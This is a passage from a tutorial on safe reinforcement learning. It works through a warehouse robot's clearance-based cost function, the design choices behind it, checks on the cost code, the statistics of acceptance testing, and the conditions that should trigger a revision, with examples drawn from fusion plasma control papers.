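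Other work has specified quantities closer to the hazard. In *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV* (2025), which is about shutting the plasma down safely, users set limits on four quantities, including the growth rate of the vertical instability. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) gave coil limits their own scores in a simulation of the EAST tokamak in China, and counted successes separately from the reward. The controller formed the intended type of plasma in 86% of 1,024 scenarios and still had it at the end of the episode in 58%. The paper defines success by the first measure, but the second is more relevant to an operator who needs the plasma to last.

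### The completed robot specification

The warehouse robot needs enough clearance to stop, plus an allowance for sensor error. At a speed of $v$ metres per second, this required distance is

$$D(v)=0.2v+\frac{v^2}{4}+0.15.$$

The first two terms add up to the stopping distance, which is 1.4 m at 2 m/s. The last term adds three standard errors of 5 cm each, bringing the required distance to 1.55 m. This falls to 0.60 m at 1 m/s and 0.31 m at 0.5 m/s, so the robot can pass people closely if it slows down. This specification omits the extra half metre used in earlier examples, because it would penalise a robot that slowly passes someone in a narrow aisle.

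With $d$ as the clearance, the cost at each time step is

$$c=\max\Big(0,\;\frac{D(v)-d}{0.15}\Big).$$

The cost is 0 at the required distance and 1 when only the stopping distance remains. At any shorter distance, the robot can't stop before reaching a standing person, which counts as a real violation. The cost also reflects severity, with a value of 10.3 for contact at 2 m/s and 2.1 for contact at 0.5 m/s. The software sets the cost to zero while the robot is stationary so that it isn't penalised when a worker walks up to it. This creates a jump in the cost at zero speed, so the designer trains with PPO and a dual variable instead of a pathwise method.

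| Part | Choice | Rejected alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Injury to a person struck by the moving robot | All collisions: hitting a carton would count the same as hitting a worker |
| Constraint quantity | Clearance minus required distance | Time-to-collision: infinite when the robot follows closely at a worker's pace |
| Sensor and error | Laser scanner, standard error 5 cm; exact simulated clearance for the training cost | Training cost from the scan: people behind shelves would cost nothing |
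| Look-ahead | Stopping distance at the current speed | Learned reachability value: little gain at 2 m/s, and an unknown error |
| Cost curve | Straight line from the required distance | Indicator: no warning before a violation |
| Aggregate | Total per delivery, averaged over deliveries | Average per time step: a longer route would lower it |
| Cost limit | 0.001 per delivery | Benchmark limit of 25: allows a violation in every delivery |
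| Acceptance measure | Share of deliveries with a real violation | Average training cost: doesn't show how many deliveries were unsafe |
| Runtime monitor | Brake when the estimated clearance is below $D(v)$ | Alarm on the daily average cost: too late to prevent an injury |

The cost limit follows from the acceptance target of at most one unsafe delivery in 1,000. Every violating step costs at least 1, so by the union bound, an average total cost of 0.001 per delivery is enough to meet that target. If the dual variable keeps rising because the robot cannot meet the limit, the designer should first look at the robot's speed and routes.

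A delivery counts as unsafe if the robot drove too fast to stop in time, and most such deliveries would end without contact. At 100 deliveries a day, the target allows one unsafe delivery every ten days, which would be far too many if each caused an injury. Contact therefore needs its own limit, and any contact in testing should stop the release.

The 1.55 m distance also depends on three assumptions. First, the 0.2-second delay covers everything before braking starts, including the age of the scan and the wait for the next control step. Another tenth of a second would add 20 cm at full speed, more than the 15 cm sensor allowance. Second, three standard errors are enough for that allowance. They cover 99.9% of single readings, but keeping the risk below 5% over 100 independent readings would take 16.4 cm. Third, the person stands still. If workers may walk towards the robot at 1.5 m/s, the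 operator must lower the speed in shared aisles or increase the required distance to 3.35 m.

At a blind corner, the monitor should assume that someone is standing just out of sight. If the corner is 0.6 m away, this limits the robot to 1 m/s.

### The checks, in order

The designer should start by comparing the cost's gradient with a finite difference, because this takes minutes and a coding mistake would invalidate everything that follows. When the cost is positive, its slope with respect to speed is $(0.2+v/2)/0.15$, which is 8 at 2 m/s. At a clearance of 1.5 m, the code should return 0.2535 for a speed of 1.99 m/s and 0.4135 for 2.01 m/s. Dividing the difference between these costs by 0.02 gives 8, which matches the formula. A different answer often means a wrong sign or mixed units. Test points should be away from the corner where the cost becomes positive. At a clearance of exactly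 1.55 m, the two speeds fall on either side of that corner, so the finite difference is about 4 even if the code is correct. PPO doesn't use this slope, but the comparison can still reveal errors in the cost.

Next, the designer should check that the cost ranks recorded incidents correctly, using whole encounters instead of single moments. In one of the four invented situations used earlier to test rankings, a robot 1.5 m from a worker was closing at 1.5 m/s, and the outcome was harmful. The cost at that moment is zero because the robot needs only 0.86 m to stop. The situation therefore ties with the two harmless ones, and the AUC is only 0.75. But if the robot never brakes, the cost becomes positive at about 1 m, and the total over the encounter reaches 26 by the time of contact. A recorded injury with a total of zero would be a serious failure, even if the average ranking were good.

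The third check is to retrain with a different curve, such as the square of the same cost. The squared cost also starts at the required distance and equals 1 at the stopping distance, so the same cost limit still bounds the share of unsafe deliveries. When half the sensor allowance is used up, the cost is now 0.25 instead of 0.5. The designer should train several policies with each curve and compare their actual violations. If violations differ more between the curves than among policies trained with the same curve, the result depends on the curve's shape, and the designer should find out why before choosing one. The TCV experience is a reason to repeat this comparison on the real robot, because the curve that works better in simulation may not work better there.

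Finally, the designer should count real violations separately from the training cost, using software independent of the cost code so that a mistake in one does not hide violations from the other. This software can use exact positions in simulation and ceiling cameras on a test floor. The monitor should be on, as it will be in service, but the designer should record how often it brakes, since a policy that passes only because the monitor keeps intervening needs more training.

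### How many deliveries to test

Suppose the true chance of a violation is $p$ per delivery, and deliveries are independent. The chance of seeing no violations in $n$ deliveries is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that $p$ is below 1 in 1,000, this chance must be at most 5% when $p=0.001$:

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999}\approx 2{,}995.$$

The robot therefore needs about 3,000 clean deliveries, or 83 hours of driving at 100 seconds each. If the designer decides beforehand to allow one violation, the number rises to about 4,740. Showing that contact happens in fewer than one delivery in a million would take 3 million clean deliveries, so the test counts an earlier danger sign instead.

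A policy that only just meets the target will usually fail this test. Even a policy with a true rate of 1 in 3,000 has only a 37% chance of passing, and a 90% chance requires a true rate of about 1 in 28,000. Repeating the test until something passes makes a pass by luck more likely. If the designer tests ten policies that each have a true rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. The designer should therefore choose one final policy using other data and test it on fresh deliveries.

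Independence is often the weakest assumption. If the 3,000 deliveries use only 30 floor layouts, 100 on each, deliveries on the same layout will tend to succeed or fail together. If their outcomes have a modest correlation of 0.05, the 3,000 deliveries provide about as much information as $3{,}000/(1+99\times0.05)\approx 500$ independent ones. Observing no violations would then show only that the rate is below about 6 in 1,000. Adding layouts would help much more than adding deliveries on each one.

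The test deliveries must also resemble the robot's real work. Adishchev and colleagues spread their scenarios evenly over the possible targets, which helps reveal where a controller fails. Their controller kept the plasma to the end in about 74% of scenarios with target currents below 300 kA, but in only 28% of those above. The overall figure of 58% would therefore be too low for an operator who rarely uses high currents. A warehouse test should draw its layouts, loads and foot traffic in the proportions expected in service, and use a separate set of difficult cases to find weaknesses.

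A rate measured over 3,000 simulated deliveries applies only to the simulator. The operator can start with slow, supervised deliveries on the real floor and raise the speed as evidence accumulates. At 100 deliveries a day, running the same test in the real world takes 30 days, and changing the policy during that time restarts the count.

### What should trigger a revision

Any contact with a person should trigger an investigation, even if nobody is hurt. If the cost was high before the contact, the constraint quantity worked and the policy or monitor failed. If the cost was zero, the specification didn't cover the danger, and the designer has to start again from choosing the constraint quantity.

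Regular measurements can reveal other problems before an incident. If a heavier load or a dusty floor weakens the braking, the required distance increases. If an audit with a better instrument finds a standard error of 8 cm instead of 5, the required distance at full speed rises from 1.55 to 1.64 m. The monitor needs the new distance immediately, before any retraining, and the robot should slow down until the monitor has been updated. A rise in emergency stops is also a reason to investigate, because the scanner, the policy or people's behaviour may have changed.

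New shelving, a new shift pattern or a retrained policy requires a new acceptance test and another check of the incident rankings. If someone proposes a looser cost limit because deliveries are too slow, the people who approved the original limit should decide whether to allow it. Raising the limit from 0.001 to 0.01 could allow ten times as many unsafe deliveries.
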